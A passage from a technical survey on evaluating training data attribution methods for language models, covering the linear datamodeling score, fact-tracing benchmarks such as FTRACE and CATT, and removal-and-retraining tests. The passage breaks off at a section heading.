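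The sign convention for the scores also has to match the measured output. If a positive score marks a helpful document, the measured output should be one that rises as the model improves, such as the negative of the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has four documents, and an attribution method gives them scores of 4, 2, 1 and −3 for some query. With $\alpha = 1/2$, there are six possible subsets. The evaluator trains a model on each and measures an output for which higher is better.

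| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Actual rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | −2 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |

The ranks differ by one in two rows and agree in the other four, so the squared differences $d^2$ sum to 2. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

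$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} = 0.94.$$

The method gets 14 of the 15 comparisons between subsets right. No set of four scores could get all 15 right, because adding fixed scores would rank documents 1 and 2 in the same order whichever document they were paired with. In fact, document 2 gives a higher output than document 1 when paired with document 3 (0.7 against 0.6), but a lower one when paired with document 4 (0.2 against 0.5). This reversal could mean that the documents interact, or it could be noise from training only one model per subset. The six outputs aren't enough to tell which.

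### Settings and costs for language models

Bae and colleagues average the LDS over as many as 2,000 queries. Most of their cost comes from the repeat runs on each subset.

The most directly comparable experiments on a language model come from one team. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from scratch on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, which they split into 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens. They used 100 subsets, each containing half the training sequences, and 487 held-out sequences as queries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used the same setup and trained five models per subset, 500 in total.

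In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) moved to larger models. They used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open language model project, at four sizes from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, pretrained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. At each size they built 256 subsets to establish the target outputs, and they tested 500 queries. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on four instruction and safety datasets, using 100 subsets for three of them and only five for the fourth, SafeRLHF.

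Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. One pass of all 500 GPT-2 models over their half-size subsets therefore takes about $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A single training run of the largest nanochat model takes about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$, about seven times as many. Retraining a model of that size from scratch on 256 half-size subsets would take about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$, nearly 900 times as many as the GPT-2 pass. In the *LoRIF* paper, Li and colleagues call the LDS infeasible for the models of 7 and 70 billion parameters and use a test that doesn't require retraining. Deng and colleagues distribute trained models with their library because some attribution tests require hundreds or thousands of retraining runs.

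### Scores for language models

Each of the two 2026 papers introduces a new method. One of them, LoRIF, is a version of the influence function that compresses the stored gradients. It stores LoGra's projected gradient for each layer, a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix, as a product of two thin matrices with $c(d_1 + d_2)$ entries in total. It compresses the curvature matrix in a similar way. The space saved allows a larger projection, which loses less information.

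STRIDE is closer to a datamodel. For each training subset, it learns a small correction to the model's output, computed from the hidden states. The correction makes the subset's documents more probable and changes predictions on other documents as little as possible. Applying each correction to a query gives one simulated response. STRIDE then solves nearly the same penalised regression as a datamodel, using the simulated responses in place of the outputs of retrained models.

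The table gives LDS values for these and other methods. AirRep, one of the methods Dagli and colleagues compare with their own, scores documents using learned representations of the text.

| | GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 (2025) | GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 (2026) | nanochat, Nemotron-ClimbMix | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Alpaca | Qwen2.5-0.5B, SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Dagli and colleagues | Dagli and colleagues | Dagli and colleagues |
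| Subsets | 100 | 100, five runs each | 256 | 100 | 5 |
| TracIn or gradient dot product | 0.063 | 0.058 | | 0.092 | 0.106 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | | | | |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 0.312 | 0.113–0.127 | 0.069 | 0.248 |
| TrackStar | | 0.262 | | | |
| LoRIF | | 0.343 | | | |
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.394 | | | |
| AirRep | | | 0.141–0.159 | 0.226 | 0.461 |
| STRIDE | | | 0.158–0.179 | 0.243 | 0.400 |

The nanochat ranges cover the four model sizes, except that AirRep has no score for the largest. *STRIDE* says in its text that LoGra also could not finish at that size, but lists a LoGra score of 0.114 in its results. The 2026 GPT-2 column shows each projection method at its largest storage setting.

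In the 2026 GPT-2 experiment, the gradient dot product and LoGra used projections of the same size. The main difference between them is LoGra's curvature correction, which raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312. EK-FAC had the highest LDS but took 20 hours to score 487 queries because it recomputes the training gradients, while LoRIF took under five minutes. Representation similarity scored only 0.010. In the 2025 paper, learning how much weight to give each part of the network improved all four of the paper's methods. EK-FAC, for instance, rose from 0.151 to 0.183.

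All of these scores are far below 1. Dagli and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that can be converted into the share of comparisons a method gets right. On nanochat, STRIDE has a $\tau$ between 0.108 and 0.130, so STRIDE picks the subset with the higher output about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. EK-FAC's score of 0.394 corresponds to about 63% under the standard conversion for normally distributed data.

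### Comparing scores across experiments

LoGra's LDS ranges from 0.069 to 0.312 in the table, so the same method can score very differently in different experiments. EK-FAC scores 0.151 in one GPT-2 column and 0.394 in the other, even though both experiments have the same four authors and use the same model, corpus, queries, and number and size of subsets. However, the 2026 experiment averages five models per subset, while the 2025 protocol mentions no repeats. The 2025 implementation also applied EK-FAC's curvature estimate to projected gradients, which lose some information, while the 2026 implementation used the full gradients.

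Settings also affect the LDS within a single paper. In the *LoRIF* experiments, LoGra scored 0.137, 0.214 or 0.312 depending on the size of the projection. STRIDE's 0.17 on nanochat and LoRIF's 0.34 on GPT-2 don't show that LoRIF is twice as good, because the two experiments used different models, corpora, subsets and amounts of noise. LoGra, the only influence-type method in both, scored about 0.11 to 0.13 on nanochat and up to 0.31 on GPT-2, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the set-up.

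An LDS is less reliable when it is computed from fewer subsets. For a method with no predictive value, the Spearman correlation on one query has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, which is 0.10 with 100 subsets and 0.50 with five. Averaging over hundreds of queries reduces this error, but less than it would if the queries were independent, because every query uses the same subsets. A lucky draw of five subsets can raise the score on many queries. This may be why TF-IDF, a word-overlap formula similar to BM25, gets 0.249 on SafeRLHF and only 0.072 on Alpaca. Published error bars can be too narrow for the same reason. Li and colleagues give EK-FAC's 0.394 a margin of ±0.013 from resampling the queries, which doesn't include the uncertainty from the draw of the 100 subsets.

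### Effects that do not add up

The LDS predicts the output for a subset by adding scores, so it can't measure whether a method captures interactions between documents. If two documents state the same fact, for instance, the model's answer may stay the same when either one is removed but change when both are, and no pair of fixed scores describes this correctly.

Park and colleagues answer that nearly all attribution methods assume additivity anyway. It is an axiom of datamodels, and first-order methods such as influence functions imply it. They also found that datamodels predict retrained outputs well for an image classifier and for a BERT model that judges whether a sentence answers a question. If interactions between training examples dominated, even the best additive scores would have failed. This is good evidence that additivity was a workable approximation for those two classifiers,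 but weaker evidence about pretrained language models, whose corpora may state the same fact thousands of times.

An evaluator can test non-additive predictions on the same retrained models. For example, Simfluence, which simulates training runs and can represent interactions between training examples, could predict an output for each subset directly. The evaluator would then correlate those predictions, instead of sums of attribution scores, with the measured outputs.

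Researchers may also design methods to suit the test. Dagli and colleagues, for example, train STRIDE with "LDS regularisation", a term that rewards additive responses. The term applies to simulated responses rather than to the outputs used for grading, so it doesn't leak the answers. It could still help STRIDE on a test that assumes additivity without making it any better where documents interact. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that their learned weights are not an example of "metric hacking", since the LDS plays no part in learning them and they also improve the detection of mislabelled images.

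### Order without size

In the worked example, multiplying all four scores by 100 would leave the LDS at 0.94. Subtracting 5 from each score would also leave it unchanged, because every subset has two documents and every sum would fall by 10. The new scores would be −1, −3, −4 and −8, so all four documents would appear harmful. The LDS therefore doesn't measure whether a method gets the size of the effects right, or even whether the top-ranked documents helped.

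For many uses, the order of the effects is enough. An engineer deciding which documents to inspect first doesn't need to know how much each one changed the loss. Several methods, including TrackStar, don't try to predict that amount, so a test that required it would fail them on something they weren't designed to do.

A safety researcher may want to know whether a set of documents accounts for most of a behaviour or hardly any of it, which depends on the size of the predicted changes and not only their order. The Pearson correlation partly tests this, because it depends on the relative sizes of the predictions. Dagli and colleagues report it for STRIDE on nanochat, where it is lower than the Spearman correlation at every model size (0.109 against 0.160 at 897 million parameters). However, rescaling all the scores or shifting them by a constant does not change the Pearson correlation, so checking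 absolute size requires comparing the predicted and measured changes directly.

### Random halves and targeted removals

People usually use attribution scores to find the few documents that matter most, but these documents may contribute little to the LDS. Suppose ten documents each change the output by 0.01, and another 100,000 have effects with mean zero and standard deviation 0.0005. If the effects are additive, the ten documents account for only 4% of the variance in the output across random halves of the training data. A method that scores those ten perfectly and every other document as zero gets an LDS of about 0.2, while a method that scores the ten as zero and the rest perfectly gets about 0.98.

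Random halves also rarely omit every copy of a repeated fact. If ten documents state it, a random half omits all ten about once in a thousand draws. With 100 subsets, there is about a 90% chance that every subset contains at least one of the ten, in which case the evaluator never sees what the model does without the fact.

Random subsets are more practical because the same retrained models can be used for every query and method, whereas targeted removal requires new models for each query and each method's choice of documents. Bae and colleagues use both tests. For targeted removal, they remove the top-ranked examples for 100 correctly classified test items and check whether the retrained models get those items wrong.

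Li and colleagues offer evidence in the *LoRIF* paper that the LDS reflects how well a method ranks individual documents. On a small task with 1,024 training examples, they removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time, with 50 pairs of matched seeds for each. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, and LoGra's had 0.365. The LDS also ranks LoRIF above LoGra. They then compared the LDS with the tail-patch score, which takes one more training step on a method's top-ranked documents and measures how much more probable the query's text becomes. Across methods and settings for GPT-2 small, the two measures rose together almost linearly, with representation similarity as the main exception.

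The *STRIDE* results fit this pattern less well. STRIDE has the highest LDS on nanochat, but training on its top-ranked documents changed the log-probability of the query by nearly the same amount as training on random documents. The difference was never more than 0.0125, and it went against STRIDE in two of the twelve settings. A high LDS therefore doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked documents have a distinctive effect, at least over a few training steps.

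### The ceiling that noise sets

Retraining noise limits the LDS of even a perfect method, just as it limits the correlation with leave-one-out effects. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true average outputs across subsets and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs on the same subset. With $R$ runs per subset, the perfect method's ordinary correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/R}},$$

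and its Spearman correlation is usually slightly lower. If $\sigma$ is twice $s$, the ceiling is 0.45 with one run per subset, 0.75 with five and 0.98 with 100.

In any one experiment, this noise lowers every method's correlation by about the same factor. The methods should still rank in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink and become harder to detect. Repeat runs raise the maximum correlation that the noise allows, and fixing all the randomness, as in MAGIC, removes this limit.

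An evaluator with repeat runs can also estimate the ceiling by dividing each subset's runs into two groups and checking how well the two sets of averages agree. Without this estimate, the evaluator can't tell whether an LDS of 0.16 reflects a weak method or noisy measurements.

EK-FAC's score rose by a factor of 2.6 between the two GPT-2 experiments. By the formula, averaging five runs per subset instead of one can multiply a correlation by at most $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, and only if noise is much larger than the real differences between subsets. If the 2025 measurements came from single runs, averaging could therefore explain much of the increase but not all of it. The rest most likely came from using full gradients instead of projected ones.

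## Fact tracing

The LDS requires hundreds of retrained models, and it mostly reflects how a method scores the bulk of the corpus. Fact tracing takes far less computation because it requires no retraining, and it measures only the top of the ranking. An evaluator picks a fact that the model can recall, identifies the training documents that state it, and checks whether an attribution method ranks those documents above the rest. However, the evaluator doesn't know which documents caused the model to learn the fact, only which ones state it.

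### Scoring a ranked list

The documents that state a fact are its proponents. Suppose four documents in a corpus state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and a method's top five include two of them, in second and fourth place. Precision at 5 is the share of the top five that are proponents, here 2/5. Recall at 5 is the share of all proponents that reached the top five, here 2/4. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first proponent, here 1/2, and averaging it over a set of queries $Q$ gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

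$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}.$$

MRR depends only on the rank of the first proponent, so a method that finds one and misses fifty others can still get a perfect score. Recall can instead understate how well a method does, because if 100 documents state a fact, even a perfect top ten has a recall of only 0.1.

### FTRACE

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. They found facts that a pretrained model didn't know, fine-tuned it on sentences that state them, and treated those sentences as the proponents.

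The training sentences came from TREx, a collection of encyclopedia abstracts annotated with the facts in each sentence and the positions of their subjects and objects. For each fact, the team hid the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap. The queries came from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that other researchers had generated from templates for the same facts. The team used the annotations to link about 448,000 training sentences to 31,000 queries. A sentence could produce several training examples with different gaps, so the team gave each sentence the highest score among its examples.

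The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model from Google. Fine-tuning raised the share of queries with the right answer among its top three predictions from 24% to 47%. For the main comparison, the team kept only facts whose answer was outside the top three before fine-tuning and in first place afterwards. Even these facts may not have been learned in fine-tuning. The pretraining data of mT5 include all of Wikipedia, so the model may have already partly learned them, and fine-tuning may just have made them easier to retrieve. The annotations also mostly cover literal statements. A sentence placing Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu could teach a model that he was born in Hawaii without counting as a proponent.

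Computing gradients for all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too long, so for each query the team scored only a candidate set made up of every proponent, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. Leaving out the rest of the corpus can raise a method's MRR but never lower it. It doesn't raise BM25's MRR, because BM25's top results are all in the set. A method that loses to BM25 on the candidates would therefore also lose on the full corpus, but one that beats BM25 on the candidates might not do so on the full corpus.

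| Method | MRR | Recall at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any example with the right answer | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.560 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| Hidden states, fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| Hidden states, pretrained model | 0.606 | 0.549 |
| TracIn plus hidden states, fine-tuned | 0.585 | 0.617 |
| TracIn plus hidden states, pretrained | 0.677 | 0.616 |

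BM25 had the best MRR without any tuning, while the other methods were tuned over layers and other settings. The gap in recall was small, and TracIn combined with hidden states matched BM25.

TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining than with checkpoints from fine-tuning, the stage that supposedly taught the facts. The opposite would be more natural if TracIn were detecting which sentences taught the model. mT5 may have partly learned the facts from Wikipedia, or TracIn may have been mostly detecting similar text. Akyürek and colleagues favour the second explanation for the method that compares hidden states. That method worked best with the embedding layer, which gives each token a vector before the model has processed its context, so it was largely comparing words, as BM25 does.

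The team suspected that two features of the data favoured BM25. The queries and the proponents shared names and phrases, and the model already knew many of the facts. They call the second problem saturation. Once the loss on a fact is near zero, so is its gradient, and a gradient method has nothing to detect. To remove both problems, they built a synthetic version, FTRACE-SYNTH, with 5,000 invented entities. They gave each entity four spellings, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and paraphrased the relations between entities.

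On this version, TracIn had an MRR of 1.00, compared with 0.996 for hidden states and 0.877 for BM25. Proponents made up 99.5% of TracIn's top ten and 52% of BM25's. TracIn's recall at 10 was only 0.08 because each fact had far more than ten proponents. These scores again come from a small candidate set, so TracIn might do worse against all 3.19 million examples. The experiment also removed the shared wording and the prior knowledge together, so it is unclear which of the two had given BM25 its lead.

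### TrackStar and the tail-patch test

FTRACE covers only what a model learns in fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues extended the test to pretraining, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, rescales gradients, projects them and corrects them for curvature, then compares them by cosine. It could search the model's whole pretraining corpus, so it did not need a small candidate set. TrackStar did better than earlier gradient methods, but BM25 was still better at finding passages that entail the fact, meaning that someone who believed the passage could conclude that the fact is true.

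The team also wanted to know whether the retrieved passages affect the model, and used the tail-patch test for this. With one more step of plain gradient descent on a retrieved document $z$, the score is the change in the probability of the answer $y$ to the prompt $u$:

$$p\big(y \mid u;\ \theta - \eta \nabla L(z, \theta)\big) - p\big(y \mid u;\ \theta\big).$$

TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the right answer more than BM25's did, although fewer of them stated the fact.

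The tail-patch test is the only one in this section that intervenes on the model, and it takes just one training step per document. But it favours gradient methods because, as in the reasoning behind TracIn, one small step changes the answer's loss roughly in proportion to the gradient dot product. Ranking documents by gradient similarity therefore partly ranks them by what the test measures. The test also measures the effect of training on a document once more at the end of training, so a document that taught the model a fact early on may add nothing the second time and score near zero.

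### Corrupted names and invented encyclopedias

In the multi-task benchmark *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove BM25's advantage while keeping the text natural. In the documents that support a fact, they consistently replaced names with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the documents stated a coherent falsehood. The table gives recall at 50, followed by MRR.

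| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.305 / 0.771 | 0.236 / 0.683 | 0.313 / 0.826 |
| RepSim | 0.376 / 0.790 | 0.552 / 0.758 | 0.625 / 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 / 0.768 | 0.465 / 0.786 | 0.226 / 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 / 0.836 | 0.584 / 0.839 | 0.626 / 0.970 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 / 0.766 | 0.485 / 0.881 | |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution now consistently beats the simpler baselines. The gradient cosine does beat BM25 on every model and both measures, often by a wide margin. The claim is too strong for the other methods. On Pythia-1B, the dot product and EK-FAC have slightly lower MRRs than BM25, and on the 8-billion-parameter model the dot product does far worse than BM25. RepSim, which the benchmark counts as a baseline, practically ties with the gradient cosine on the largest model. Corrupting the names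 mainly hurt word matching. It didn't show that gradients are needed, and EK-FAC's curvature correction added almost nothing to the dot product's recall. (EK-FAC has no score on the largest model because it could not scale to it.)

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses a benchmark called FakeWiki, made up of 3,537 encyclopedia articles that language models wrote about things that don't exist. The team continued the pretraining of nine open models on these articles and rewritten versions of them. The hardest distractors are "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the question. A query succeeds if any valid version of the source article appears in the top ten, which is more lenient than ordinary recall. The best of eleven text-retrieval baselines, chosen separately for each setting, averaged 37%, and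 a ranker that the team trained on known pairs of responses and sources averaged 52%. Both fell below 20% when the question was indirect.

The experiment used neither retraining nor influence functions, so it tests provenance, meaning which article supports the answer. The team warns against interpreting a high rank causally. The training data also contained several versions of each article, so the test couldn't show which version the model had learned from.

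### CATT

These benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and models at once, so a difference in their results has no clear cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which varies the corpus one property at a time. The paper fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts using LoRA.

In the first task, Function Bindings, each fact pairs a made-up function with the one made-up value it returns for every integer. The functions and values are new tokens that the team added to the vocabulary, so the model can't have been trained on them before. A language model wrote the training documents in seven genres, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is". No training document about f2 may contain the phrase "the output of" or use an input between 1 and 100, so the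 model can't answer by repeating text from a document.

A second version adds one distractor for each fact document. The distractor has the same format as the query and ends in the correct value, but it is about a different function, as in "The output of g2(31) is v2".

The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a rule might send suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other suitcases to the Cedar queue, whatever their other three properties are. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The queries use a noun and a combination of properties that no document contains.

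The measure is recall at $N$, where $N$ is the number of documents that state each fact. A perfect ranking scores 1 at every $N$, and a random ranking scores 0.02 with 50 facts and no distractors. The last two columns are averages over $N$.

| Method | Function Bindings, $N=1$ | $N=10$ | $N=50$ | With distractors | Rule Routings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
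| TRAK, larger projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

As more documents state each fact, TRAK's recall collapses and EK-FAC's drops by about a third. Every gradient method fails when there are distractors. RepSim is weak throughout. It ranks distractors above the true documents almost every time, because it compares the model's state at the last token and a distractor is nearly identical to the query. BM25 is close to perfect. The number of facts matters less for most methods, but EK-FAC's recall at $N = 10$ falls from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts doubles from 50 to 100.

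TRAK's recall drops sharply partly because its standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, recall still falls as $N$ rises, but only to 0.51.

The experiment also doesn't completely isolate the effect of repeating a fact across documents. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so it made 200 passes over the documents when $N = 1$ and 4 when $N = 50$. Each document had less effect at high $N$ both because others stated the same fact and because the model trained on it fewer times. Fixing the number of passes instead would have made the number of steps vary, which is the same tradeoff as choosing between fixed steps and fixed epochs in retraining.

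Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34% in the three models that the team checked. Attribution in models that have lost this much ability may differ from attribution in models that people use.

### Why the answer token disappears

The CATT team traced much of the failure to the loss function. Training uses cross-entropy, which is the loss $-\log p$ for a token that the model gave probability $p$. Write $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the token's log-odds. Then $p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is

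$$-\frac{e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}} = -(1-p).$$

By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta(-s).$$

The gradients of cross-entropy and the negative log-odds point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times as large, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the three tokens' raw scores are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, while those of the negative log-odds are −1, 0.5 and 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, but the negative log-odds gradient does not.

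By the end of fine-tuning, a model that has learned a fact gives a very high probability to the token that states it. If that probability is 0.999 and a filler word's is 0.3, cross-entropy multiplies the first token's gradient by 0.001 and the second's by 0.7. The token that states the fact therefore contributes very little to the document's gradient, and averaging over about 240 tokens dilutes its contribution further. In one Rule Routings document, the highest-scoring tokens were item names rather than the name of the queue, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500.

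TRAK uses log-odds gradients, but its score also includes the factor $1 - p$, averaged here over the document's tokens, and this factor brings the problem back. In CATT it was below 0.01 for the fact documents, which the model had memorised, and nearly 0.2 for the distractors. That gave the distractors about a twentyfold advantage, which was enough to rank a distractor first for every query.

The team made two changes that apply to most gradient methods. They replaced the cross-entropy gradient with the log-odds gradient, and they scored a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. They did not change the curvature estimates. For six methods that could use both changes, average recall rose by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the gradient dot product).

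| Method | Function Bindings | With distractors | Rule Routings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

Without distractors, the log-odds gradient accounted for nearly all of the improvement, raising the dot product from 0.07 to 0.99 with every token included. Choosing the top tokens mattered when there were distractors, largely because distractors are short. Averaging over the whole document dilutes the evidence in a distractor of about 12 tokens far less than the evidence in a longer fact document. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product from 0.05 to 0.85.

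After the correction, the plain dot product matched EK-FAC on both versions of Function Bindings, so the curvature term made no difference there. It still helped on Rule Routings, where no gradient method came close to BM25.

It is debatable whether the cross-entropy gradient was wrong. Another training step on a memorised token would change the model very little, and the small gradient reflects that correctly. But the model learned the token earlier, when $p$ was low, and a gradient from the final checkpoint can't show this. TracIn does use earlier checkpoints, and before the correction its recall on Function Bindings was 0.21, three times the dot product's. The log-odds gradient discards the information about how much the model could still learn from a document and keeps the direction in which the document pushes the model, which makes it better at detecting evidence. Only retraining can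 show whether it also better predicts the effect of removing a document.

### Why the verdicts on BM25 conflict

BM25 won on FTRACE's real facts, on TrackStar's pretraining corpus and on CATT, and lost on FTRACE-SYNTH and mostly on DATE-LM. This may be because BM25 wins when the model already knows the facts, since saturation makes gradient methods less effective. However, the CATT result is evidence against this explanation: CATT's facts were as new to the model as those in FTRACE-SYNTH, and BM25 still beat the standard form of every gradient method.

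The clearer difference is whether the query and the proponents share rare words. In FTRACE-SYNTH, the same entity can be spelled differently in the query and the document. In Function Bindings, the name f2 is a single token that appears in the query and in every document about f2, but never in a document about another function. Finding the proponents takes one word match, which is what BM25 does best. Rule Routings documents share their property words with the query in much the same way. All of CATT's settings include these shared words, so the benchmark can't measure how much worse BM25 would do without them. The CATT paper calls for future datasets where text overlap is not a reliable shortcut.

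The other part of the explanation is how researchers implement the gradient methods. On CATT, the dot product's recall ranged from 0.07 to 1.00 with the same model and documents, depending on the loss and the choice of tokens. On FTRACE, TracIn with pretraining checkpoints lost 0.33 of its MRR when the team stopped scaling the gradients to equal length. When BM25 beats a gradient method, the result may therefore hold only for the version tested.

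BM25's advantage is useful to someone who wants evidence for a fact, because a factual question nearly always contains a name. But BM25 would return the same list for a model that was not trained on the corpus. If BM25 scores highest on a benchmark, the benchmark's labels can be recovered from the text alone, and the result does not show what the model learned from.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

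When the facts are invented, the model must have learned them from the proponents as a group, but some proponents may not have contributed, and other documents may have. If fifty documents state the same fact, the model might have learned it just as well from any ten of them, yet fact tracing still judges a method by whether it ranks all fifty above every other document.

CATT's distractors might be among the other documents that contribute to an answer. They are the only training documents that contain the query's wording, and each one ends in the right answer to some query. Training on "The output of g2(31) is v2" may well make v2 more probable after "The output of f2(67) is". The benchmark counts a method as wrong if it ranks the distractor highly, but the method could be right about the distractor's effect on the model. The answers didn't depend on the distractors. With five or more documents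 per fact, the models that the team trained without them answered every test question correctly, while average accuracy with distractors was between 78% and 99%. But this comparison removes all the distractors at once and measures only accuracy, so a single distractor could still have made its own answer more probable.

The passages that state a fact and the passages that teach it to a model may overlap more as models scale. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained on more tokens. In small models, the two sets of passages can differ greatly. When the CATT team retrained a 300-million-parameter mT5 on FTRACE without any of the passages labeled as stating 50 facts, the model still answered most of the 50 correctly.

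## Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining

Fact tracing checks whether a method's top documents state the fact, but the model may not have needed those documents to learn it. An evaluator can test this by deleting them, retraining the model on the rest, and measuring how much the behaviour weakens. The LDS also uses retrained models, but its random subsets rarely omit everything that matters to one query. Removal and retraining instead deletes the documents that a user of the method would look at first.

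### The procedure

1. Choose queries on which the model shows the behaviour, and rank the training documents for each.
2. Delete the top $k$ documents, either for one query or for a group of queries at once.
3. Train again from the same starting point with the same settings, using several seeds.
4. Measure how far the behaviour drops compared with models trained on all the data, and plot the drop against $k$.
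5. Repeat with $k$ random documents, with BM25's top $k$ and, if labels exist, with the documents that state the answer.

Removing random documents shows how much damage comes from losing any $k$ documents. BM25 ranks documents by word overlap without using the model, so a method that can't beat it has gained nothing from using the model. Removing the documents labelled as stating a fact tests whether the model learned the fact from them.

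The number of training runs depends on step 2. If 100 queries each get their own removal set, comparing five methods at five values of $k$ with three seeds takes 7,500 runs. Pooling the queries into one removal set reduces this to 75. However, a document removed for one query may then affect another, so the result is a measure of the pooled set rather than of each query's own ranking.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

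Every method should remove the same number of distinct documents. Pooling the top-ranked documents from many queries can make these numbers differ, because a method that ranks the same documents highly for many queries removes fewer distinct ones. The control models also need the same seeds and amount of training as the models trained on reduced data.

The control model must also be retrained. Evaluators usually select queries that one particular model answers correctly, so that model scores 100% on them. Some of those answers depended on its random seed, and a new model trained on the same data will get some of them wrong. An evaluator who measures the drop from 100% counts these errors as an effect of removing the documents.

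Finally, the evaluator should test the retrained model on queries other than those used to choose the deleted documents. If the model gets worse at everything, the documents may have been generally useful, with no particular connection to the chosen queries.

### TRAK on FTRACE-TREX

Park and colleagues applied this test to FTRACE-TREX, the fact-tracing benchmark made from encyclopedia abstracts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. On the ordinary ranking test, TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, far above TracIn's 0.09 but far below BM25's 0.77.

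They then took 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning and built three reduced training sets. For the first, they deleted TRAK's top 500 examples for each fact, 17,914 in all. For the second, they deleted BM25's top 500 examples for each fact, 18,146 in all. For the third, they deleted all 10,780 examples labelled as stating one of the facts. The full corpus has 1.56 million examples, so they never removed much more than 1% of it.

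Average accuracy on the 50 facts across eight models fell by 34 percentage points after retraining without TRAK's examples, 10 without BM25's and 12 without the labelled ones. Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's poor ranking score reflected a flaw in the benchmark. They suggest that a model may combine facts from different texts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, or may learn a pattern, for example working out "Korean" from a sentence about Bulgarians. Labelling errors are another possible explanation, though the team doubt that these alone could explain so large a gap.

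TRAK and BM25 can reasonably be compared because they removed nearly the same number of examples, but the labelled set was about 40% smaller. Park and colleagues also measured every drop in accuracy from 100%, the score of the model used to select the facts, so all three figures include any drop that retraining with a new seed would have caused by itself.

### The repetition with equal budgets

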